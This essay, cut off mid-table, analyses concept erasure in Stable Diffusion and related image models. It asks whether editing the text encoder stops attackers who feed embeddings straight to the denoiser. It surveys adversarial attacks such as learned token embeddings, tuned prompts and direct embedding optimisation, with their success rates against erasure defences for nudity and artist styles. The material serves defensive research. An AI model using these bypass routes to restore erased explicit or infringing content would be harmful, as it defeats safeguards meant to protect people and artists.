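# Whether a robust text encoder can protect an image model whose denoiser accepts arbitrary embeddings

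## How a text-to-image model is built and where an attacker can reach it

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The best-known family with open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run and change) is Stable Diffusion, which a group of academic and commercial labs released in 2022. Such models train on captioned images collected across the web, and they learn to do things that someone is likely to object to, such as imitating a living painter or producing explicit images. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content.

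A text-to-image model is a series of separate networks. Some erasure methods change the network that processes the prompt, and others change the one that generates the image. Someone who has the model's files can feed data directly into any network in the series.

### From a prompt to a picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed the underlying design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into much smaller grids of numbers, called latents, and to restore them. The network that generates images, the denoiser, then works only on latents. To generate an image, the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, the denoiser uses those vectors to turn noise into a latent, and the decoder (the second half of the autoencoder) turns that latent into pixels. Hugging Face's documentation page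 *Text-to-image* lists 860 million parameters for the denoiser of the first Stable Diffusion and 123 million for its text encoder.

Software first splits a prompt, such as "a teapot in the style of Van Gogh", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then maps each number to a vector, the token embedding. At this stage "Gogh" has the same vector in every prompt that contains it. The text encoder mixes the token embeddings, so that each output vector also carries information from other words in the prompt. Its output is the conditioning embedding, the only form in which the prompt reaches the denoiser. In the first Stable Diffusion, this embedding always has 77 rows and 768 columns, because the software pads short prompts and cuts long ones.

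Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder and denoiser together. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used the text encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. They kept this encoder frozen while training the denoiser to respond to its vectors.

The denoiser starts from a grid of random numbers, the initial latent. At each step it predicts which part of the current grid is noise, and the software removes some of that noise before the next step. Write xₜ for the latent at noise level t, z for the conditioning embedding, and D(xₜ, t, z) for the noise that the denoiser predicts. (Many papers use z for the image latent. Here it always means the conditioning embedding.) Training takes a captioned image, encodes it, adds a known amount of random noise ε and penalises the squared error of the prediction:

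L = E ‖ε − D(xₜ, t, z)‖²

E is the average over captioned images, noise samples and noise levels. The loss has no term specific to teapots or Van Gogh. The denoiser learns what they look like because the caption helps it distinguish the image from the noise.

The conditioning embedding enters the denoiser through layers of cross-attention. Each position in the latent grid produces a query, and each row of the conditioning embedding produces a key and a value:

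Q = A·f(xₜ), K = B·z, V = C·z, output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

A, B and C are weight matrices inside the denoiser, f(xₜ) is its current features of the image, and d is the length of a key. The denoiser compares each patch of the emerging picture with every row of the conditioning embedding, converts the match scores into shares that add up to one, and gives the patch a mixture of the values in those shares. A patch where the spout is forming draws mostly on the row for "teapot". *A-STAR* (2023) maps these shares for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and the shares for each of the two words are highest where that animal appears.

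Other layers do not take the text as input. One type is self-attention, in which patches of the image exchange information with each other. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while self-attention helped to form the car in both cases.

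As the formulas show, the denoiser only multiplies z by matrices, so it accepts any table with the right number of columns, regardless of where the table came from. However, Deckers, Peters and Potthast reported in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2024) that Stable Diffusion gives corrupted images when the length of the vectors leaves a certain range. Within that range, they found that small changes to the embedding produce small changes in the picture.

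Newer models keep this division of labour. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder and a denoiser three times as large. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net, the convolutional network of the earlier versions, with a transformer in which text and image positions attend to each other. They also learn to predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in both designs meaning enters the generating network through the text encoder.

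### The null prompt and the initial latent

A denoiser that merely follows its training often follows the prompt too loosely. The standard remedy needs a second prediction, one made without any text. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got both predictions from one network by replacing the condition with a null token in a random share of the training examples. At generation time the software runs the denoiser twice per step and combines the results:

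D(xₜ, t, ∅) + α[D(xₜ, t, z) − D(xₜ, t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image. An α above 1 exaggerates that shift and makes the images somewhat less varied. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use the same method. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same random masking during training and the same linear combination afterwards.

In Stable Diffusion, the null condition ∅ is the text encoder's output for the empty string (*DiG-IN*, 2023). The denoiser still generates images under this condition, but without guidance from text. This slightly complicates erasure, because editing the text encoder can also shift the null condition.

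The rest of the variation between images comes from the initial latent. Changing the random seed changes the initial latent, so the same prompt gives a different image. The difference can be large when the prompt is vague. Deckers and colleagues give the example of "Single Color Ball", where the seed determines much of what the prompt doesn't specify.

### What erasure changes

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods by technique. Some retrain weights gradually, some compute an edit to the weights in one step, and some leave the weights alone and intervene during generation. For judging whether a method can be bypassed, it is more useful to sort by where the change is made. Encoder-side erasure changes only the text encoder or its output, while denoiser-side erasure changes the denoiser's weights.

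The standard example of an erasure objective is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the denoiser-side method of Gandikota and colleagues. They begin with the distribution of images they would like to have:

P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

P(x) is how likely the original model is to produce image x, and P(c|x) is how strongly that model associates x with the concept c. An image that looks very much like a Van Gogh thus becomes less likely, and η sets by how much. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly. But Bayes' rule rewrites P(c|x) in terms of P(x|c) and P(x), and the gradients of their logarithms correspond to noise predictions, which the model does supply. With D₀ for a frozen copy of the original denoiser, D′ for the copy in training and z_c for the conditioning embedding of the concept's name, the target becomes

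D′(xₜ, t, z_c) ← D₀(xₜ, t, ∅) − η[D₀(xₜ, t, z_c) − D₀(xₜ, t, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the one guidance adds to push the picture towards the prompt. ESD subtracts it, which trains the denoiser to move away from the concept when it receives the concept's name. At η = 1, the target is the old prediction reflected through the prediction for the null prompt.

The training needs no existing pictures. The model being edited generates half-finished images of the concept, the frozen copy makes its two predictions on each, and the loss is the squared distance to the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran a thousand updates per model. They found that tuning only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and hardly changes other painters' styles. Tuning the other layers (ESD-u) removes parts of the style everywhere, including from artists who weren't targeted,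 and they recommended it for objects and for content that can appear without being named.

This objective fixes the denoiser's behaviour only at the conditioning embedding of the concept's name. Its behaviour at other embeddings depends on how the training generalises. The objective also doesn't specify which network to train, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, build on the same loss but train the text encoder. ESD is still a common baseline, including in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which works on flow-matching models.

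In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure was permanent and that even a user with access to the weights could not bypass it. This claim is much stronger than saying the model no longer responds to "Van Gogh", and the usual measurements alone do not establish it.

### How researchers measure erasure

Researchers usually test erasure by generating images and using a classifier to detect the erased concept. Kim and Qi define the metric as the share of N prompts whose image the classifier assigns to that concept. They call it the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because a lower value means better erasure. When an attacker supplies the prompts or other inputs, the same share is called the attack success rate (ASR).

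An ASR is only as reliable as the classifier used to measure it. Farashah and colleagues count an image as showing the erased content when their detector's confidence reaches 0.6, but on one benchmark they follow earlier work and use a threshold of 0.45. The lower threshold counts more images and so raises the ASR for the same model. ASRs from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same detector, threshold and set of attempts.

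A model that produced grey fog for every prompt would have an ASR of zero, so researchers also check what erasure does to ordinary pictures. Their usual measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A pretrained image network converts each generated image and each reference image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

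A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance. The reference images are normally photographs, often from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. FID values are also hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues give the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 an FID of 16.7. Farashah and colleagues list no value for the unedited model and report one as low as 5.52 for an edited version, presumably because they use the unedited model's own output as the reference set.

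FID can also miss damage to a single concept close to the removed one, because it describes a whole collection of images. Kim and Qi give the example of a model that can no longer imitate Van Gogh and has also become worse at imitating other Impressionists. Most papers add a CLIP score, which measures how well each image fits its prompt, but it is averaged over ordinary prompts, so it can miss the same damage.

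### Notation and two kinds of risk

Farashah and colleagues write a text-to-image model as M = G∘τ, where τ is the text encoder, including its lookup table, and G is everything after it, namely the denoiser with its repeated steps and the decoder. The encoder turns a prompt p into the conditioning embedding τ(p), and G turns that embedding into an image. For a chosen concept, let h(z) be the probability, over the random initial latent, that G produces the concept when given conditioning z. If h(z) = 0.3, about three in ten seeds yield the concept.

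The function h depends only on G. This is exactly true only if we count the null condition used in guidance as a fixed part of G, as we do in this notation.

Two quantities follow.

- **Prompt-level risk** is the maximum of h(τ(p)) over all prompts p. It says how likely the concept is to appear when the attacker can supply only text and has found the best text there is.
- **Conditioning-level risk** is the maximum of h(z) over all conditioning embeddings z, whether or not any prompt leads to them.

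The maximum over prompts can never exceed the maximum over embeddings, because every τ(p) is a conditioning embedding. The size of the gap has to be measured. Prompts of limited length from a finite dictionary form a finite, though enormous, set, while z ranges over a continuous space with 77 × 768 = 59,136 dimensions in the first Stable Diffusion. Much of that space yields corrupted images, but those embeddings don't lower the maximum.

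Farashah and colleagues define concept risk as an average over a distribution of prompts. An average is a good measure of how a model will behave for typical users, but an attacker will repeat whatever works. Suppose h is 0.02 for "a painting by Van Gogh" and for nearly every paraphrase, but 0.7 for one odd string of tokens. The average risk is then about 0.02, while the prompt-level risk is at least 0.7.

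Apart from classifier errors and chance, a measured ASR is a lower bound on these maxima. If an attacker tries many prompts, each with fresh noise, the expected ASR is the average of h(τ(p)) over those prompts, which cannot exceed the maximum. A high ASR therefore proves that the risk is high, but the risk may still be high when a particular search fails and gives a low ASR. The maximum also does not measure how much effort it takes to find the input that attains it.

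### The points of entry

The table lists the places where an attacker can intervene, roughly in order of the access they need.

| Point of entry | What the attacker supplies | Access needed | Does it pass through the text encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text | A text box or a web interface | Yes |
| Token embedding | A new vector in the lookup table | The input side of the text encoder | Yes |
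| Conditioning embedding | The whole table z | The input side of the denoiser | No |
| Initial latent | The starting noise | The input side of the denoiser | No |
| Internal activations | Changes to intermediate results during generation | Control over the running model | No |
| Weights | New parameters for any part | A copy of the model that the attacker can edit | The attacker decides |

None of the middle rows requires unusual tools. Hugging Face's library documentation lists ready-made conditioning embeddings and initial latents as ordinary optional inputs for varying a picture, and the 2026 version of the page still lists both. The library can also run a user's own function after every denoising step, which lets the user change the intermediate latents.

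However, finding an embedding that produces a given object is harder than supplying one to the model. Attackers usually need to calculate how the output error changes with each number in the embedding. This calculation runs backwards through the denoiser, so it requires the denoiser's weights, although it doesn't change them. Kim and Qi, who classify attacks by whether they need access to the denoiser, call such access rare in practice. They are right about hosted services, but every user of a model with open weights has this access.

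Both definitions of risk leave out the initial latent, because h averages over it. An attacker who can choose seeds and keep the best picture therefore has a higher chance of success than h(z). If h(z) = 0.05, twenty independent seeds give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

Papers use the word "embedding" for both the second and third rows, so the distinction is easy to miss. Textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word*, works in the second row. Given three to five pictures of an object such as a teapot, it creates a pseudo-word and adjusts that word's token embedding until prompts such as "a photo of [pseudo-word]" reproduce the pictures. It minimizes the ordinary noise-prediction loss and keeps all weights fixed. Gal and colleagues meant it for putting one's own cat or toy into new scenes. *Circumventing Concept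 Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) later used it against models from which concepts had been erased. In both uses, the learned vector enters at the bottom of the text encoder, which mixes it with the rest of the sentence before passing the result to the denoiser. If someone has altered the text encoder, the learned vector goes through the altered version.

Deckers and colleagues worked in the third row, also for a harmless purpose. They used the text encoder only to produce the conditioning embedding of a real prompt, then adjusted that embedding directly to make the picture sharper or more pleasing, without changing any weights. Textual inversion can reach only those z that τ produces from some sequence of token embeddings, and with one learned word in a fixed sentence it has 768 numbers to adjust. Optimising z directly can adjust all 59,136 numbers in z and is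 not limited to what τ can produce. An experiment in which textual inversion fails against an altered text encoder therefore does not measure that model's risk from attacks on the conditioning embedding.

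## What a robust text encoder achieves against prompts

An attacker who can only type prompts is limited to the conditioning embeddings that prompts produce. A developer can protect a model against this attacker by retraining the denoiser to draw the concept less readily, which lowers h, or by retraining the text encoder so that no prompt leads to an embedding where h is high. The second method, encoder-side erasure, leaves h unchanged. It has produced some of the lowest published attack success rates against adversarial prompts, which an algorithm has tuned to bring an erased concept back.

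### Why defend at the encoder

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for intervening at the text encoder. The denoiser receives the prompt only through the conditioning embedding, so Tian and colleagues argue that removing a concept from the embedding is enough to keep it out of the image. They also expect fewer side effects, because the encoder processes a prompt once, while the denoiser often runs 50 times per image and even a small change to its weights acts at every step. Many denoiser-side methods mainly edit the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which they take as a sign that the text is the right thing to edit.

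The encoder is also small. Zhang and colleagues note that it converges faster than the denoiser, and that one retrained encoder can work in several models built around the same original encoder.

Another argument comes from research on where a model processes visual attributes. Basu and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt, restores the activations of one layer at a time and checks whether the picture recovers. They found that a single early layer of the CLIP text encoder accounts for attributes such as style, and Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) build on this result in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. In the denoiser, the same attributes are spread over many layers, which Farashah and colleagues give as a reason why denoiser-side erasure tends to damage unrelated content. Someone who wants to remove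 Van Gogh's style therefore has an obvious layer to edit only in the encoder.

This is good evidence about how the words "Van Gogh" get their effect. It is much weaker evidence about where the model stores what a Van Gogh looks like, since the encoder only outputs vectors and the denoiser generates the image. The difference doesn't matter against an attacker who can only enter text prompts.

### AdvUnlearn: training against an attacker

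AdvUnlearn (Zhang et al., 2024) adapts adversarial training from image classification, where developers attack a classifier during training and teach it to resist the examples that fooled it. AdvUnlearn uses prompts as the attacks and trains in rounds of two steps.

First the algorithm plays the attacker. It puts a prefix in front of the concept's name c and adjusts the prefix until the edited model behaves as the original model did for the bare name. Write τ for the original encoder, τ′ for the edited one and D for the denoiser, which stays the same. The search looks for the prompt p* that minimises

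E ‖D(xₜ, t, τ′(p)) − D(xₜ, t, τ(c))‖²

The prefix is a free vector at the encoder's input, so the attacker used in training is not restricted to real words. In each round, the attacker starts from a random vector and takes 30 gradient steps.

Then the algorithm repairs the encoder. It updates τ′ to lower

L_ESD(p*) + γ · E ‖D(xₜ, t, τ′(r)) − D(xₜ, t, τ(r))‖²

L_ESD is the squared-error loss of ESD, evaluated at the adversarial prompt instead of the concept's name. The model thus learns to steer away from the concept on the prompt that had just made it generate the concept. The other term, weighted by γ, is the retain-set penalty. It grows when the edited encoder changes the denoiser's prediction for r, one of 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of [object]". The two steps alternate a thousand times.

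When Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser adversarially without the penalty, the ASR for nudity fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, but the FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. Adding the penalty restored image quality but removed most of the robustness gain. They then moved the training to the text encoder. The table gives their comparison for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for tokens to add to a prompt and was not used in AdvUnlearn's training.

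| Method | Network it changes | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain ESD on the encoder has the lowest ASR, but its FID of 59.10 means that the model has largely stopped making normal pictures. The two AdvUnlearn rows are more useful to compare because their FIDs are nearly the same. Between them, the attack succeeds about a third as often when the training changes the encoder.

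FID makes the result look slightly better than it is. The CLIP score fell from 0.311 for the unedited model to 0.290, while ESD on the denoiser kept it at 0.302. When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty weight γ from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score rose from 0.282 to 0.300, but the ASR also rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. The choice of harmless prompts also affects the ASR. They had a language model remove prompts related to the concept, and without this screening the ASR was 38.03%.

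Objects and styles are easier to block. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD. AdvUnlearn's FID of 16.96 and CLIP score of 0.308 were both close to the original model's. The attack brought back churches in 6% of attempts against AdvUnlearn (60% against ESD), parachutes in 14% (58%), garbage trucks in 8% (26%) and tench, a fish, in 4% (48%). AdvUnlearn's images usually still showed the rest of the prompt. For example, "garbage truck in a parking lot" produced a parking lot.

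The number of layers that need retraining follows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining only the first layer of the encoder was enough for objects and styles, but robustness for nudity kept growing as they retrained more layers. The localisation finding therefore holds better for some concepts than for others, at least under attack.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the encoder they had trained against nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into three other models, without further training. It reduced the ASR from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen, and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. Zhang and colleagues describe Protogen and DreamShaper as less similar to the original, and present the result as a success for a plug-in defence. The encoder does succeed in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it is a weak defence in DreamShaper,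 where about three in five attacks still succeed. A likely reason is that h depends on the denoiser. The training pushed prompts towards embeddings that were safe for one denoiser, and another may respond to the same embeddings differently.

### TEA: making concept prompts look like harmless ones

AdvUnlearn takes about 15 hours to train. Farashah and colleagues report about 5 seconds for TEA, their 2026 method, which does not search for attack prompts.

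TEA trains the text encoder on pairs of prompts. One prompt contains the concept, and the other, called the anchor, describes a similar scene without it. For Van Gogh, a pair might be "a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh" and "an oil painting of a harbour at night". A small network, the discriminator, classifies each vector that the encoder outputs as coming from a concept prompt or an anchor. The encoder is trained to cause misclassifications by moving the vectors of concept prompts until they resemble those of anchors. A preservation loss keeps the anchors' own vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as in the original encoder. Without this loss, the encoder could cause the same misclassifications by scrambling the vectors of all prompts.

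The discriminator is designed to examine every word of the prompt, including words such as "harbour" that occur on both sides. Because the encoder mixes the words of a prompt, the output vector for "harbour" may also contain information about Van Gogh. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that name the concept (nudity, in this test), the ASR on the MMA list of adversarial prompts was 28.30%, compared with 1.20% when they aligned every word.

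Farashah and colleagues also prove a bound. Let R_c be the average concept risk over a distribution of concept prompts and R_a the average over concept-free prompts, both for the edited model. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + ½d

The divergence d measures how well classifiers from a chosen class can tell concept embeddings from concept-free ones. It is twice the largest absolute difference, across all classifiers in the class, between the share of concept embeddings a classifier flags and the share of concept-free embeddings it flags.

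The proof uses the fact that the average of h over a group of embeddings equals the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the share of embeddings with h above t. For each t, testing whether h is above t is a yes-or-no classifier. If the chosen class includes all of these classifiers, the shares for the two groups never differ by more than d/2, so neither do the averages. Suppose the model draws Van Gogh's style for 1% of concept-free prompts, and no classifier flags concept prompts more than 5 percentage points more often than the others. Then d is 0.10 and R_c is at most 6%.

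That 6% is an average over concept prompts and over the random initial latent, so one prompt in a hundred could still produce a Van Gogh every time. Adversarial prompts also fall outside the bound's distribution, which in practice consists of sentences written by a language model. Farashah and colleagues estimate the divergence d with a linear classifier and find that TEA lowers it at every layer of the encoder, most strongly near the end. But the bound needs a class of classifiers that includes thresholds on h, which depends on the whole denoiser, and a linear classifier may fail to separate two groups that the denoiser still treats differently. The bound explains why aligning the two groups is a sensible aim, but only testing against attacks can show whether it stops them.

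TEA reduced the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.58% to 1.14% across three published lists of adversarial prompts for nudity. In the same test, AdvUnlearn reached 1.38% and DES, which also retrains the encoder, reached 1.18%. These differences are too small to matter. TEA's advantages over AdvUnlearn are its speed and a higher CLIP score (30.72 against 29.17; the original model scores 31.45).

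Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a harder case because it has three text encoders and a transformer as its denoiser. TEA retrains all three encoders, which lowered the average attack success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. The better of two rival methods lowered it to 24.86%. Farashah and colleagues then loaded two of the retrained encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training, and the average rate there fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining successes are detector errors. On one list of prompts, the usual nudity detector flagged 48.10% of the images, including some of clothed people, while a second detector based on a vision-language model flagged 16.46%.

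For Van Gogh's style, Farashah and colleagues used a perceptual distance called LPIPS to measure how much the pictures differed from the original model's. TEA scored 0.40 on prompts that name Van Gogh and 0.18 on prompts that name other artists. AdvUnlearn scored 0.40 and 0.22, so TEA is slightly more selective. A large distance shows only that a picture has changed, and it could still look like a Van Gogh.

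### HiRM: a small edit aimed at the final output

Lee and colleagues found that applying the causal-tracing result literally doesn't work well. They retrained the encoder's first block so that the block's output for nudity-related prompts moved towards random vectors. On a set of real user prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.81% to 0.75%. But the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187, so the model had also stopped following ordinary prompts. Their explanation is that early layers hold features shared by many concepts, and that the encoder combines these into particular meanings only in its last layers.

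Their method, HiRM, therefore separates the place of the edit from the place of the target. It changes only the weights of the first block, but it computes the loss on the output of the last one. For a prompt with T tokens the loss is

(1/T) Σ ‖hₜ − s·vₜ‖²

where hₜ is the final vector at position t (not the probability h), vₜ is the direction to push it towards, and s sets the strength. In one variant vₜ is random. In the other it comes from a broader category, so that "Van Gogh" moves towards "painting".

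Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the two HiRM variants have ASRs of 22.54% and 19.01% for nudity, compared with 78.17% for the unedited model. These results are about as good as AdvUnlearn's, though the tests were different. In Lee and colleagues' own table, SalUn, which edits the denoiser, does better, with an ASR of 9.80%, but it produces worse pictures (an FID of 11.33, against 6.75 for the better HiRM variant). So a denoiser-side method can also resist adversarial prompts, if its developer accepts the loss of quality.

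The paper's most useful result is that combining HiRM with denoiser-side erasure blocks more adversarial prompts than either does alone. The two methods change different networks, so a developer can use both. On FLUX.1-dev, ESD alone let through 41.05% of one set of adversarial prompts, and HiRM alone let through 37.89%. Together they let through 12.63%, with almost no change in the CLIP score. That is slightly better than the roughly 16% expected if the two defences failed independently. Adding HiRM to EraseAnything, a denoiser-side method built for FLUX, reduced the share from 29.47% to 3.16% on the same prompts.

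Lee and colleagues call the effect synergistic, and it is on these prompts, but it is much weaker on the MMA prompts. With HiRM added, ESD improved from 7.10% to 3.30%, whereas independent failures would have given less than 1%. A third denoiser-side method, CA, got slightly worse, going from 3.20% to 4.40%. Evidently, either some MMA prompts beat both kinds of defence for the same reason, or the detector makes the same mistake on them each time.

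### Semantic Surgery: editing the output at run time

A developer can also leave all the weights alone and correct the conditioning embedding after the encoder has produced it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, do this by subtraction. With z for the embedding of the user's prompt, z_c for that of the concept's name and z_∅ for that of the null prompt, the denoiser receives

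z′ = z − ρ(z_c − z_∅)

The difference in brackets is the direction that represents the concept. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of how strongly the concept is present in the prompt, based on the angle between z and that direction. If the prompt is unrelated to the concept, ρ is close to 0 and the embedding barely changes. A fixed edit to the weights cannot adapt to each prompt this way.

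The method removes several concepts at once by encoding their names together as one phrase. Subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would twice remove what all birds have in common, and damage prompts about other birds.

Xiong and colleagues also describe a problem they call latent concept persistence. The denoiser sometimes draws the concept even after the subtraction, because it learned in training which things go together. For example, a motorway scene could easily still contain cars after someone subtracts "car". Their remedy is an optional second pass. A detector inspects the finished picture and, if it finds the concept, the software repeats the process with a stronger subtraction.

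This contradicts Tian and colleagues' claim that erasing a concept from the embedding is sufficient. An embedding with no trace of the concept can still have an h well above zero, because h depends on the denoiser's learned tendencies as well as on the text. The problem probably also affects encoders with edited weights when a prompt describes a scene that strongly suggests the erased object without naming it. The subtraction is also only a step in the software around the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip it, though users of a hosted service cannot.

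### What "white-box" means in these tests

Several of the figures above come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the weights of the erased model and can calculate gradients through it. The term does not imply that the attacker may do anything they like with the model. Farashah and colleagues assume that the attacker acts only through the model's inputs, with or without gradients, and they exclude attacks that change the weights. In their white-box tests, the attacker uses gradients to write a better prompt, which the model then encodes in the normal way.

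Encoder-side erasure does very well under these rules. TEA had the lowest ASR of the methods compared in each of three white-box attacks for nudity. In a test with ten erased celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 4% of attempts against TEA, 6% against AdvUnlearn, 38% against GLoCE, a recent denoiser-side method, and 92% against ESD. With 50 attempts per model, the difference between TEA and AdvUnlearn is one picture. These white-box figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 come from ready-made lists of prompts, which are a milder test because nobody had tuned them against the edited encoder.

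In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five known attacks against AdvUnlearn to compare them with their own text-free attack. The table shows their results for nudity beside those Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. CCE is the attack from *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

| Attack | What it searches for | Gradients of the erased model? | Point of entry | ASR, Zhang and colleagues | ASR, Xiang and colleagues |
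|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Nothing new; it reuses prompts made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | Prompt | Not tested | 1.70% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompts that lie close to the concept in the encoder's output space | No | Prompt | Not tested | 2.11% |
| P4D | Tokens that make the erased model's noise prediction match the original model's | Yes | Prompt | 19.72% | 18.31% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Tokens that help the erased model denoise a picture of the concept | Yes | Prompt | 21.13% | 23.24% |
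| CCE | One new token embedding, learned from pictures of the concept | Yes | Token embedding | 39.44% | 76.76% |

Access to gradients makes attacks much more effective, even when the attacker can only write text. The ready-made prompts almost never work, while prompts tuned against this model work about one time in five. None of the five attacks supplies a conditioning embedding directly, so all of them must pass through the edited encoder.

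### Learned token embeddings

CCE, the attack in the last row, is textual inversion turned against an erased model. Even by AdvUnlearn's own account, it works better than any of the prompt attacks. Zhang and colleagues report the following results for objects and for Van Gogh's style:

| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk (prompt) | CCE (token embedding) |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
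| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the search space. A prompt attack must pick its tokens from a finite dictionary, while CCE can use any point in the embedding space. That must be part of the explanation, but AdvUnlearn's own training attacker also uses free vectors, so the encoder was trained against this kind of input. However, the training attacker runs many short searches, each starting from a new random vector, while CCE runs one much longer search and learns from images. The strength of the training attacker affects robustness in general. When Zhang and colleagues cut its search from 30 steps to one to save time, the ASR of UnlearnDiffAtk rose from 21.13% to 28.87%.

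The comparison with other erased models is more worrying for encoder-side erasure. Of the eight that Xiang and colleagues tested on each concept, AdvUnlearn was the most vulnerable to CCE, both for nudity and for Van Gogh's style. For Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 2% of attempts and against ESD in 32%, but CCE reversed the ranking, succeeding against AdvUnlearn in 44% and against ESD in 8%. The style figures need some caution, because Xiang and colleagues noticed that CCE often produced portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of applying his style to other subjects. Still, the pattern makes sense, because ESD changed how the denoiser responds to embeddings, while AdvUnlearn left the denoiser as able to produce a Van Gogh as before. CCE only has to learn a token that the encoder turns into an embedding that still works.

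The two papers report success rates of 39.44% and 76.76% for the same attack on the same method. Neither paper explains the gap, but their other numbers make some causes unlikely. Xiang and colleagues used 142 test prompts for nudity, and the two rates correspond to 56 and 109 successes out of 142, so both papers probably used the same number of prompts. The gap is also too wide to be chance. The erased model and the detector are unlikely causes, because the two papers nearly agree on the prompt attacks (30 and 33 successes for UnlearnDiffAtk, 28 and 26 for P4D).

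The remaining possible explanation is how each group learned and used the token. Xiang and colleagues learned it from 142 pictures belonging to the 142 test prompts, so it was trained on the scenes it would have to reproduce. They then put it in front of each prompt and kept the prompt's own words. Zhang and colleagues write only that they learned the embedding from multiple images and inserted it into the prompt. If they used fewer pictures, or pictures unrelated to the test prompts, a lower figure would be unsurprising.

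The results for Van Gogh suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Xiang and colleagues learned the Van Gogh token from just six pictures and tested it in one plain sentence, yet their ASR was 44%, against 28% for Zhang and colleagues. However, each figure is based on about 50 pictures, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The set-up of Xiang and colleagues favours the attacker, but this hardly matters for estimating the risk, since a real attacker can choose the same set-up. An attack success rate is only a lower bound, so 76.76% is the figure to use for an attacker who can add a token to the encoder's dictionary.

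## The argument that an attacker can skip the text encoder

Prompt attacks and learned tokens both pass through the edited text encoder. Someone who has the model's files can skip the encoder and feed embeddings directly to the denoiser, which accepts any of the right shape. If such embeddings can bring the erased concept back, editing the encoder protects only against people who use it.

### The premises

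1. Encoder-side erasure leaves G, which is everything after the text encoder, as it was. It therefore leaves h unchanged, where h(z) is the probability that G produces the concept from the conditioning embedding z.
2. The attacker can hand G a conditioning embedding directly.
3. The attacker can find an embedding that evokes the concept at modest cost.
4. This attacker is one whom the defence is meant to stop.

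The conclusion is that the edit does not change the conditioning-level risk, however far it lowers the prompt-level risk, so the defence fails against someone it is meant to stop.

Premise 1 alone implies that the conditioning-level risk stays the same, because that risk is the maximum of h(z) over all z, and its definition does not involve the encoder. But an unchanged maximum would be harmless if nobody could supply the embedding that attains it, or if finding that embedding took years of computing. Premises 2 and 3 rule out these possibilities. Premise 4 concerns the purpose of the defence, so no experiment on the model can settle it.

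An example with invented numbers shows how the two risks can differ. Suppose a model has only three conditioning embeddings, with h(z₁) = 0.90, h(z₂) = 0.02 and h(z₃) = 0.01, and the erased concept is Van Gogh's style. A developer edits the encoder so that no prompt produces z₁ any more.

| Prompt | Original encoder | h | Edited encoder | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
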